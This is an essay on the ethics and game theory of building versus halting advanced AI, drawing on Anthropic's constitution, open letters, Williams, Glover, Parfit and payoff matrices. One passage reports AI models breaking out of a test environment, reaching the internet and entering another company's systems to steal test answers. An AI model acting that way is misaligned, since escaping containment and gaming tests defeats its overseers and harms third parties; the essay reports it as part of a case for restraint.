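# Building or Withholding Advanced AI: Individual Choice, Collective Choice and the Enforceability of a Moratorium

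## What is being decided, and by whom

Several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) believe it could do catastrophic harm, but they build it anyway, arguing that a rival will if they do not. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, gives this reasoning in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how it wants those models to behave. The document calls AI potentially one of the most dangerous technologies in human history. Anthropic sees no contradiction in developing it all the same, arguing that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the front than to give up that ground to others. It calls this strategy "a calculated bet". *Claude's Constitution* also says that a wiser and more coordinated civilization would probably develop AI with more caution and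 less commercial pressure, but that Anthropic takes full responsibility for its actions regardless.

The bet answers the question of what one company should do, given that others will build. The remark about a wiser civilization concerns what all the developers and governments involved should do together. Much of the dispute over advanced AI arises because people disagree about which of these questions they are facing. Anyone who takes the collective question seriously has to ask whether a coordinated international halt would be worth having and whether anybody could enforce it.

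### The technology and the terms

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers. Developers produce a model through a training run, in which specialised chips process enormous amounts of data and adjust the numbers until the model performs well. Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI. Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. Rule-makers care about compute because it is easier to measure than intelligence. A compute threshold, the amount of training compute above which a rule applies, serves as a stand-in for capability. It is an imperfect one because algorithmic progress (improvement in methods) lets developers reach the same capability with less compute.

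Advanced AI means AI at or beyond the most capable systems of the day, including systems that could outdo people at most intellectual work. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) describes what this might lead to, a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can work alone on a task for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field. Only a frontier developer, meaning a company or state project able to train the most capable models, is in a position to build advanced AI or superintelligence. The American companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta come up most often in what follows.

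A moratorium, or halt, is a binding stop to a defined kind of AI development, for a set time or until stated conditions are met. A permanent ban has no end date or conditions for lifting it, although a halt that lasts until someone proves safety could become permanent if nobody ever does. A slowdown reduces the pace of development without stopping it. "Pacing", a term the companies adopted in 2026, is a form of slowdown. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it does not mean halting training, only that companies take adequate time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm it.

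### Who can decide, and what

The smallest decision-maker is a single researcher. In September 2026 an Anthropic employee quit over concerns about the technology's safety, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). A resignation withdraws one person's work, and the company can hire someone else. A company can cancel or delay its own training runs, but not another company's. A state can bind every company on its territory and put pressure on foreign ones through trade, but it cannot legislate for another state. A group of states can agree on a common rule, but a holdout state may refuse to join.

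Besides building or stopping, each of these actors can slow down. They can limit the scale of what they build, by ruling out training runs above a compute threshold, or the kind, by ruling out superintelligence but allowing narrower medical or scientific tools. They can also proceed only if certain conditions are met. Joe Carlsmith, one of the two lead authors of Anthropic's constitution, writes on AI risk in a personal capacity. He thinks it reasonable to make dangerous development illegal until a neutral third party certifies that the developer has met clear safety standards. He would ask for safety cases at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight.

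### Restraint alone and restraint together

In a March 2026 essay, Carlsmith sorts these choices by how many actors they need. In individual restraint, one actor slows or stops regardless of what others do. A developer that is ahead can do this by "burning a lead", or using its head start for safety work. A company six months ahead of its nearest rival can stop for up to six months before the rival catches up. A developer can also drop out of the race and accept that it will fall behind. Carlsmith gives several reasons why one might. It may judge the risk of continuing too high, or refuse to be the one that destroys humanity even if someone else will. It may hope to ease the pressure on other developers a little. Or it may want to act as it wishes everyone in its position would, without expecting that they will.

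A great advantage of individual restraint is that it requires no one else's agreement. But a developer in the lead can hold back only until others catch up, which may be very soon when everyone is racing. If a developer drops out, the danger remains because others continue, though the developer can still publish safety research for them to use.

Restraint is collective when several actors slow or stop because of an agreement, a law or pressure that binds them all. A company that delays a model on its own judgment is exercising individual restraint, but the same delay is collective if it is required by a statute that also holds back the company's competitors. Unlike individual restraint, collective restraint therefore needs verification, the means by which parties check that the others comply, and enforcement, whatever stops, punishes or deters those who violate a halt or refuse to join it.

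Carlsmith is more hopeful about such restraint within one country, because part of a state's ordinary job is to solve coordination problems that private actors will not. He thinks restraint between countries is much harder. Treaties, inspection bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, and export controls already exist, and he thinks each could help, but no body has the authority over states that a government has over companies. Carlsmith is unsure that creating one would be desirable, even if it lowered the risk from AI, because it would concentrate power.

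Some leaders have offered to restrain AI development if others do, but have not done so alone. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at Davos in early 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed suit, according to Lord Hunt's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. Reviewers for a safety index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause that they had made on their own, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

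### Why anyone would hold back

Most calls for restraint stem from the fear that people will build AI systems that act against their makers' wishes and that nobody can correct or switch off. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that researchers usually combine two ideas here, misalignment and recursive self-improvement. Misalignment is a gap between a system's goals or behaviour and what its developers intended, and it may not show until the system has more autonomy. Recursive self-improvement is AI taking over the work of designing and training its successors, so that each generation might build the next faster than people could. Nolan also describes the incident that made the fear vivid. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test environment, reached the open internet and entered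 the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. The damage was minimal, but Amodei fears what a more capable group of models with the same tendencies would do.

Others think the fear is overblown. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), which appeared some weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, argues mostly from the record so far. It notes that three years after the first famous warning, AI has spread and improved, humans have survived, and unemployment is a low 4.3%. This is fair evidence against predictions of disaster by 2026, but weaker evidence about systems that nobody has built yet. Amodei himself acknowledged in January 2026 that AI might not advance as fast as he imagines, that the risks might never materialise, and that there is "some chance" the sceptics are right.

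### Three public calls

The first famous warning was *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published on 22 March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The letter called on all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and the labs were to spend it writing shared safety protocols with outside experts. The letter asked the labs to do this voluntarily, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly.

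A few days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) gave the details. Most researchers regarded the computation used in a training run as a good proxy for a model's power, so the pause could apply to runs above some threshold. Products already on the market and other AI research could continue. The institute also believed that the labs would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to keep going, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure.

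No such commitment came. Six months later, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that the letter's organiser, Anthony Aguirre, was placing his hopes in a British government summit on AI safety that November. After a year the letter had more than 30,000 signatures, according to *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024), and the Future of Life Institute conceded that the pause had not happened, but pointed to the political momentum since. Amodei has since said that the idea made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well, as the models were too weak to show the failures that researchers needed to study. He compares it to learning human psychology from bacteria. He objects to the timing more than to pausing itself, and thinks the situation in 2026 is totally different.

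The supporters of the institute's second call, on 22 October 2025, included Prince Harry, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The one-sentence statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and under control, and until the public strongly supports it. It sets no time limit and is not addressed to anyone, though only governments could impose a prohibition.

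Even supporters of the statement described it differently. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures, according to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban and contrasted it with the temporary pause of 2023. The proposal is for a binding stop that ends when stated conditions are met, which makes it a moratorium. The definition of superintelligence also varied. Hardin's press release defines it as outperforming all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, while the statement's preamble, reproduced by the blogger Zvi in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, defines it as significantly outperforming them on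 "essentially all". A prohibition based on the press release's definition would take effect much sooner.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported over 50,000 signatures, and the institute's own count later passed 134,000. The institute also released a poll in which 64% of Americans agreed that superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. No prohibition followed, but later campaigners built on the statement. Hunt, a Labour member of the House of Lords and former minister, cited it when he urged Britain to lead states towards a moratorium, and researchers have drafted a treaty that would put one into effect.

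The third call came from inside the companies. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that in June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, and disclosed that Claude now wrote more than 80% of its internal code. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, more than a thousand employees of frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately. They asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

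The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and numbered 1,324 when Willison (2026) wrote about the letter in early August. They were a small part of the workforce. An early tally in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, gives 9.8% of employees at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind, with senior people over-represented. Signatories also disagreed about slowing down. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world must coordinate to slow down in order to survive. His colleague Micah Carroll thought that even an indefinite ban might become urgent, and a third OpenAI signatory was against stopping at all. All three could sign a request for the option to slow down. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long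 warned of extinction from AI, thought the wording far too soft, given that experts, by his account, put the chance of the technology destroying civilization at either 2–20% or over 90%.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. On 12 September Amodei went further and wrote that developers must now improve their models more slowly, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also called for a slowdown (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Amodei's plan starts with individual action and ends with collective restraint among states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators continuing access, much like that of employees, to check its safety practices. This does not by itself slow development. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need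 government help because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible".

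## Treating the decision as one actor's own choice

Amodei's plan begins with what one company can do by itself. Some people think the whole matter can be settled at that level, because each developer only has to decide whether to build superintelligence and can make that decision without waiting for anyone else.

The main argument for this view is about responsibility. Bernard Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism*, describes the common idea that "each of us is specially responsible for what he does", and less so for what other people do. The directors who approve a training run are responsible for it, and if it ends in catastrophe, the fact that another company was planning the same thing is a weak excuse.

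A promise never to build superintelligence is also easier to keep than a promise to build it carefully enough, because a company can tell when it is about to break its word. A company that promises to be careful enough has to decide again every few months what "enough" means, while investors wait and rivals release new models. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, observes that companies can revise their voluntary safety policies even while following the proper procedure for doing so. He thinks this shows the limits of relying on such policies, especially as the stakes of competition rise.

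Refusing to build advanced AI is easiest to justify for someone who thinks superintelligence would be fatal no matter who built it, as Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky do. If they are right, a careful developer would do no better than a careless one, and no one would gain by building it first.

### What a yes or a no leaves out

But the outcome depends on what other developers do, and if only one company refuses to build advanced AI, the danger may stay about the same. A developer can also choose a middle course by slowing down, limiting what it builds or setting conditions, and each of these may change the danger.

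Developers build toward superintelligence through a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last, so a company that wants a clear line has to draw it somewhere in the series. Supporters of the 2025 statement defined superintelligence in different ways, so a company could cross one supporter's line while staying well short of another's.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) raises a further difficulty about moral choices in general. Someone may do the best they can, given what everyone else is doing, and still not do what they ought. They should have asked whether they belonged to a group that could have done better still. If they could have persuaded the group to act that way, they ought to have done so. A company that quietly leaves the race might answer the yes-or-no question correctly and still fail this test if it could have persuaded others to leave too.

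One way to bring others along is a conditional promise, in which each party promises to hold back if everyone else makes the same promise. Parfit notes that this works only among people who can communicate and trust one another, and that unanimity is hard to get in a large group. He also thinks the problem is worse where there is no government over the parties, and gives the spread of nuclear weapons as an example. Still, a conditional promise is an option, and a company that considers only whether to build or withhold advanced AI will overlook it.

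The yes-or-no question is therefore much more useful to someone deciding what they could live with having done than to someone trying to work out what would make a catastrophe less likely.

### "If we do not build it, someone else will"

Once a developer accepts that the outcome depends on others, it has an obvious argument for building. This is the argument behind the bet that Askell and colleagues describe in Anthropic's constitution, and it has three premises:

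1. If we do not build it, others will build it about as soon.
2. Their building it would be no better than our building it.
3. Only the difference we make to the outcome counts for or against what we do.

If all of these are true, it is not wrong for the company to build. If the rivals' version would be worse, the company can also claim that it ought to build.

This reasoning would excuse too much. Jonathan Glover examined it in a 1975 essay, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, later published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons because somebody else would otherwise do it. Glover remarks that a contract killer or a guard at a gas chamber could offer the same defence, since someone can always be found for the work. Most people would not take the defence seriously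 from them, but explaining what is wrong with it is harder, particularly for consequentialists, who judge acts entirely by their results. As Kagan (2011) puts the problem in *Do I Make a Difference?*, a consequentialist can condemn an act only when it makes a difference. He therefore seems unable to condemn any single one of a set of acts that are terrible together.

### George and the weapons laboratory

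Williams invented a case that fits the argument closely. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, his wife has to work to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that does research into chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such research. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will still exist if George refuses, and that the job will go to a contemporary of George's who has no such scruples and would probably pursue the work with greater zeal. He is offering to help George partly because that man's zeal alarms him.

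Williams sets up the case so that if George refuses, somebody else will do the work just as soon and more dangerously. Anyone who still thinks George should refuse has to deny, as Williams does, that only the difference George makes counts. A utilitarian, who wants as much happiness in the world as possible, would tell George to accept and would think the answer obvious. Williams objects that this makes George as responsible for what the zealous chemist would do as for what he does himself. George's opposition to these weapons may be part of what his life is about, yet he would have to drop it whenever somebody with worse aims had arranged the world so that accepting would produce more happiness. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity. He does not mean that George would feel bad, since a utilitarian can include bad feelings in the calculation and will find that they count for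 little.

Williams does not think integrity always takes priority. In his companion case, a traveller named Jim comes upon soldiers who are about to shoot twenty captives. Their captain offers to let nineteen go if Jim shoots one himself. Williams supposes the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should shoot, though he denies that this is obvious.

The stakes are high for a developer of superintelligence, as they are for Jim. If taking part really lowered the chance that everyone dies, a refusal would be hard to defend on grounds of integrity alone. But Jim knows exactly what will happen if he refuses, while a developer has only an estimate, which comes largely from people who stand to gain by going ahead. The captives are also begging Jim to accept, whereas most Americans polled by the Future of Life Institute wanted developers to wait.

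Glover is less sympathetic to refusal. He names the position he is attacking after Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that a brave man may have to let the lie come into the world, but not through him. Glover thinks that people who act on this keep their own hands clean while others will probably suffer for it. They may also be confusing the judgment of acts with the judgment of people. If Jim could not bring himself to shoot, we could admire his character and still think he had decided wrongly. Glover then imagines a Jim who has concluded from an article by Bernard Williams that he must keep his integrity, even if nineteen more people die. He finds this Jim too attached to his own virtue.

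### The other effects of taking the job

Even so, Glover does not think that the chemical weapons scientist should normally take the job. He accepts that the decision depends on its results, but points out that "someone else will do it" accounts for only one of them. The scientist could do useful research instead, which the other applicants might never have looked for. Refusing on principle may also slightly change what other scientists consider respectable, whereas a disappointed applicant would only complain about the lack of jobs. The scientist who refuses can also campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job while secretly planning to work slowly, he will have to lie all the time, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life.

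The side effects of refusing depend on who refuses. Glover thinks it could matter enormously if someone like Bertrand Russell broke with the majority. For an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects, the side effects might favour taking the job. Williams similarly dismisses the idea that George might set a precedent, because George's position is not public enough. A precedent has force only if the act is public and the person has some standing.

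A frontier developer has both, so the comparison with George fails here. When a company with a reputation for caution enters the race, other companies and their investors can cite its example. Williams adds that a precedent for a good act does harm only through a kind of confusion, when people in a different situation copy it. This confusion is a real danger here, because almost any developer can describe itself as the careful one.

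Some of these effects reinforce themselves. Glover calls them spirals and compares them to a run on a currency, in which each fall in confidence leads more people to sell. Similarly, a new entrant may make its rivals think they have less time and hurry, which gives everyone else a reason to hurry too.

The entrant might reply that its own effect is too small to notice. Glover answers with a story in which a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred villagers each have a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, but they all lose their lunch. Glover holds each bandit responsible for a hundredth of the harm. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on the essay, equates that share with one villager's whole lunch. Similarly, a company that shortens everyone's timetable by a week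 has done some harm if the weeks add up, even if nobody could detect the effect of that one week.

### Harm that several people do together

Dividing up the harm does not help when one actor's share is zero. Parfit imagines that two people shoot him at the same moment and that either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter makes a difference, since he would have died anyway, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither acted wrongly. Parfit's 1984 solution was that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if it does none by itself. Two developers who each released a deadly system could not excuse themselves by arguing that the other's system would have caused the same deaths anyway.

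Parfit defines the set as the smallest group of people who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. In another of his cases, a poisoner has tricked a man into drinking something that will kill him painfully within minutes. A bystander can save a third person's life, but only in a way that also kills the poisoned man instantly and painlessly. Parfit thinks that the bystander does the right thing and that the poisoner is the real murderer, because the victim would have lived without the poison.

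A company that says it builds advanced AI only because others will is in effect claiming to be a bystander to a danger it did not create. The claim is sound if the disaster is coming whatever the company does and the company's participation does some good. But if rivals are hurrying partly because of the company, it has helped create the danger.

Parfit later withdrew the appeal to what people do together. In *What We Together Do*, a draft he marked as very rough, Parfit (1988) argues that we need only look at single acts, provided we judge them by the results the person had reason to expect. When refusing to take part cannot make things worse, and might make them better if enough others also refuse, he thinks one should refuse if there is the slightest chance that enough others will. When a lone refusal does make things worse, one has to estimate what the others will do.

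This helps to explain why people who are equally frightened of superintelligence disagree about what a company should do. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a company makes no one less safe if it alone refuses to build superintelligence, because its own would be as deadly as anyone else's. Even a tiny chance that others will follow is then reason enough to refuse. Somebody who thinks that a careful developer makes catastrophe less likely has to consider that its refusal would add risk, which a small chance that others will follow may not outweigh. That chance still matters, since, as Parfit points out, a nuclear engineer should not ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people.

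### Whether others would build it as soon

George's rival will take the job whatever George thinks about it, but a developer's rivals are watching the developer and decide partly on what they expect it to do. Suppose that five companies would each prefer that nobody built superintelligence, and that each builds it only because it believes the other four will. Each company is right about the others, but only because all five are acting on the same belief. If they could all stop believing it at once, it would no longer be true. Carlsmith's 2026 essay similarly warns that if each side assumes its opponents will defect, the assumption may be self-fulfilling.

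Glover thinks "What if everyone reasoned like that?" is a weak reply to such a company, and draws on an objection by the philosopher David Lyons. To apply the test fairly, we have to describe the act in full. We should ask what would happen if every qualified scientist took a weapons job in cases where refusing would only hand it to someone equally qualified. Nothing would change, which is what the scientist said in the first place. Some philosophers would leave other people's behaviour out of the description, but Glover thinks this leads to bad advice. For example, a state in a nuclear stand-off might disarm because it would be best if every state did, and then be destroyed because the others had not.

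Lyons's objection works well for the weapons scientist, whose replacement is ready. It works less well for the five companies, because what each would do depends on what it expects the others to do.

A more sophisticated version of the reply comes from decision theory. Perhaps a developer should follow the policy that it would want every developer who reasons as it does to follow. If they all reasoned alike, each would then stop. Carlsmith takes this seriously but does not think it means Anthropic should stop alone. Some of the companies and states in the race, and some that might enter it, seem as if they would continue whatever anyone else did. Carlsmith argues that their choices are not linked to Anthropic's in the way the reply requires, so Anthropic cannot influence them by choosing a better policy for itself.

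This is a good answer to the objection that the argument is only a self-fulfilling prophecy, but it does not show that the determined builders would get there *as soon*. Suppose that three of the five companies would stop if the others did, and that the two determined ones are a year behind. If the three stopped together, they would gain about a year without persuading anyone else. But none of the three can gain that year by stopping alone, because the other two of the three would carry on.

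### Whether a careful developer makes things safer

Carlsmith had to weigh the argument when he took a job at Anthropic. At the end of October 2025 he left Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation where he had worked for about seven years, to help design Claude's constitution. He writes that the technology Anthropic and its competitors are building has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's entire future, and that Anthropic could itself be the cause. He does not think that any developer has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, or that the medical and economic benefits justify the risk at present. The only justification he considers viable is that someone else might build the technology anyway, but he adds that people can use even this one badly, such as someone who says that others will build it regardless and wants to be part of the action.

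Carlsmith joined Anthropic because he thought working there might be his best way to help the transition to advanced AI go well. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure of this than he would like to be. A frontier developer can study the most advanced models and publish what it finds, show the public how those models misbehave, set an example for the industry, and argue for regulation or a pause. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and that they outweigh its part in speeding up the race. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he cautions that anyone who tries this thought experiment should also imagine what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

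A researcher's choice is separate from the company's, however, and Carlsmith did not treat Anthropic's overall effect as decisive for his own choice. He knows people doing valuable safety work at organisations he thinks are much more likely than Anthropic to be harmful overall. He accepts, as a first guess, that joining a harmful organisation adds to the harm, but he thinks the particular job can outweigh this. George might have said the same if the laboratory had offered him a job making its weapons less likely to escape.

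One reader commented that Carlsmith's post reads as a full justification for *not* working at Anthropic, and that he had ignored the obvious alternative of lobbying for an international treaty. Another thought that he simply weighed the same reasons differently. Carlsmith does consider whether people who want restraint should stay outside AI companies. He argues that many kinds of restraint are meant to buy time for safety research, which somebody has to do, and that a company can promote restraint by sharing credible evidence of danger. These points answer the charge that work inside a company is useless, but they do not show that he would achieve less as a lobbyist. He says that most of his doubt about joining Anthropic is over whether he could do more good elsewhere, but he does not elaborate.

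The case for Anthropic is weakest on how the company will act under pressure. Carlsmith is wary of any account in which Anthropic does the right thing even when that would cripple its business. He thinks a time may come when it should drop out of the AI race on its own, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a 30% chance that a careful developer will be the first to build superintelligence. The risk of catastrophe is 20% if a careful developer is first and 40% otherwise, so the total risk is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 40%, or 34%. If another careful developer enters and raises the chance that a careful one is first to 50%, and nothing else changes, the total risk falls to 30%.

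| Situation | Chance a careful developer is first | Risk if it is | Risk if it is not | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new entrant | 30% | 20% | 40% | 34% |
| Careful entrant, nothing else changes | 50% | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Careful entrant, everyone hurries more | 50% | 24% | 44% | 34% |
| Careful entrant, careful developers cut corners | 50% | 28% | 40% | 34% |

The four-point gain is the extra chance that a careful developer is first (20 points) multiplied by the reduction in risk that care brings (also 20 points). The gain disappears if the added competition raises the risk by four points whoever is first. It also disappears if competition makes only the careful developers less careful, raising their risk from 20% to 28%. If care made no difference, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect, there would be no gain.

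The same figures help explain why Williams and a utilitarian would describe the entrant so differently. Suppose all of the entrant's chances of being first come at the expense of careless rivals. The entrant then prevents eight percentage points of risk that those rivals would have caused, and causes four of its own. A utilitarian sees a net reduction in risk of four points. Williams would want the entrant to take seriously that it has a 4% chance of bringing about the catastrophe itself.

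Even on the best assumptions, a 30% risk of catastrophe remains. This is why Carlsmith can defend Anthropic's existence and also hold that a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any company to build superintelligence yet. A company's effect on the chance of a collective halt may matter more than whether it finishes first. Suppose that a halt would lower the risk to 10%, and that the new entrant removes any chance of one by making the race fiercer. Without the entrant, the risk is 34% if there is no halt, and each percentage point of probability that a halt happens lowers the overall risk by 0.24 points. If the chance of a halt was better than about one in six, the careful entrant has therefore raised the overall risk.

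## Two rivals: prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

The chance of a collective halt depends partly on what each side would gain by breaking it. If a state does better by building no matter what its rival does, its promise to hold back is hard to believe unless somebody enforces it. If it prefers to hold back as long as its rival does, the promise is much easier to believe. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, treats these as two different games. They are easiest to tell apart with just two rivals, such as the United States and China, and two options, building superintelligence or refraining.

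### How the two games work

A payoff matrix is a table that shows how each combination of choices would turn out for each side, with higher numbers for outcomes that side prefers. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, begins with the example of building nuclear weapons. Building them lowers a state's payoff by 1. A state that has them when its rival does not can take 2 from the rival. If both states build, each loses 1 and neither can take anything from the other.

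| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **A builds** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. If B refrains, A gets 0 by refraining and 1 by building. If B builds, A gets −2 by refraining and −1 by building. A does better by building whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They therefore both build and get −1 each, although they would have got 0 each if both had refrained. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side likes building alone best, then neither building, then both building, and likes refraining alone least.

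A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. The matrix above has just one, in which both build.

Firing the weapons is a different game. The LessWrong author assumes that each state could retaliate after an attack, but that striking first would weaken the other's retaliation. If neither fires, both get 0. A state that fires alone gets −2 because the other retaliates, and its victim gets −5. If both fire, they get −4 each. A state does best to hold its fire if the other does, and to fire if it expects the other to. This is a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a rabbit alone. It has two equilibria, one in which neither state fires and one in which both do, and both states prefer the first.

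The two rankings differ only at the top. Each side's first choice is to act alone in a prisoner's dilemma and for nobody to act in a stag hunt. Which game superintelligence resembles therefore depends on whether a state would rather be the only one to build it or have nobody build it.

### Adding the chance of doom

The LessWrong model makes the answer depend on the risk. If neither side builds, nothing happens, and both get 0. If somebody builds, there is a probability *p* that the first system escapes control, and then both sides get the doom payoff *D*, which is negative. Otherwise the side that built it wins *W* and the other side gets *L*, which is also negative. If both build, each has an even chance of being first. The author also assumes that losing is as bad as winning is good, so *L* = −*W*. One side's expected payoffs are then:

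| Situation | Expected payoff | With *L* = −*W* |
|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone | (1−*p*)*W* + *pD* | (1−*p*)*W* + *pD* |
| It refrains, the rival builds | (1−*p*)*L* + *pD* | −(1−*p*)*W* + *pD* |
| Both build | (1−*p*)(*W*+*L*)/2 + *pD* | *pD* |

The game is a stag hunt if having nobody build is better than building alone, which means that 0 > (1−*p*)*W* + *pD*. Since *D* is negative, we can write |*D*| for its size and rearrange this as *p*|*D*| > (1−*p*)*W*. Collecting the terms in *p* gives the threshold:

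*p* > *W* / (*W* + |*D*|)

The threshold is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The payoff for losing does not appear in the formula because the threshold applies when the rival refrains, and a side loses only when its rival builds.

If the rival does build, building is the better reply for any *p* below 1, and the choice makes no difference if doom is certain. The rival has already exposed everyone to the danger, so a side that joins in adds no risk and gains a chance of winning. Building and refraining both carry the same term for doom, *pD*, so it cancels out. The remaining terms are (1−*p*)(*W*+*L*)/2 for building and (1−*p*)*L* for refraining, and the first is larger because winning is better than losing.

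To see both games in numbers, let winning be worth 10, losing −10 and doom −90, so that the threshold is 10%. Here is the matrix when the risk of doom is 5%:

| | Rival refrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **You refrain** | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| **You build** | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

Building alone is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90, or 5, which is better than 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When the risk is 20%, the numbers become:

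| | Rival refrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **You refrain** | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| **You build** | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

Building alone is now worth 8 − 18, or −10, so neither side would want to break a halt the other was keeping. The author concludes that a treaty would not strictly need enforcement here, once each side was sure the other would comply. The author adds that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of doom at 10% or more. If they think doom is more than nine times as bad as winning is good, their own estimates imply a stag hunt.

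### Why AI is not an ordinary arms race

Grace (2022) had made the same point years earlier in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, which compares three games. In an ordinary arms race, building costs 1 and a side that builds alone takes 10 from the other, so both build. In what she calls the suicide race, everyone loses 10 if anyone builds, so neither side has a reason to build, even if the other does. The third game is halfway between these, with a 50% chance of doom. The payoffs are 0 if neither builds, −1 for building alone, −10 for refraining alone and −6 each if both build. Each side does best by doing what the other does, which makes the game a stag hunt.

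Grace stresses that she invented these numbers. Her payoffs put the threshold at 45%, slightly below the 50% of the LessWrong formula, because she counts the cost of building. Once the chance of doom passes 90%, that cost also outweighs the hope of winning, so refraining is better even if the rival builds.

In a 2023 article for Time, Grace wrote that somebody can get ahead and win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI. She compared the developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. They could all get there by walking carefully, but one of them considers sprinting because Bob might sprint, and he trusts himself to do it more carefully than Bob.

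AI companies are racing, but Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that people can race when it is not in their interest. Grace imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The speed of the other cities is no evidence of what is inside. This matters because people use the race to justify putting others at risk and to dismiss attempts at coordination, and both excuses depend on racing actually being in the racers' interest.

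The gains from winning may be larger for some people than for others. Grace wrote in her 2023 article that most of us have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, while researchers and investors who want fame and fortune may care a great deal. *W* is larger for them, so the risk of doom has to be higher before they would prefer that nobody build. The public could therefore be in a stag hunt while the people building the technology are in a prisoner's dilemma.

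### Carlsmith's two countries

Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion from a more realistic case. In it, if your country builds superintelligence first, there is a 50% chance of extinction, and otherwise your country holds power in the resulting world order. If the rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise the rival holds power. If neither rushes, the eventual risk of extinction is 10%, and the resulting order falls between the other two in value.

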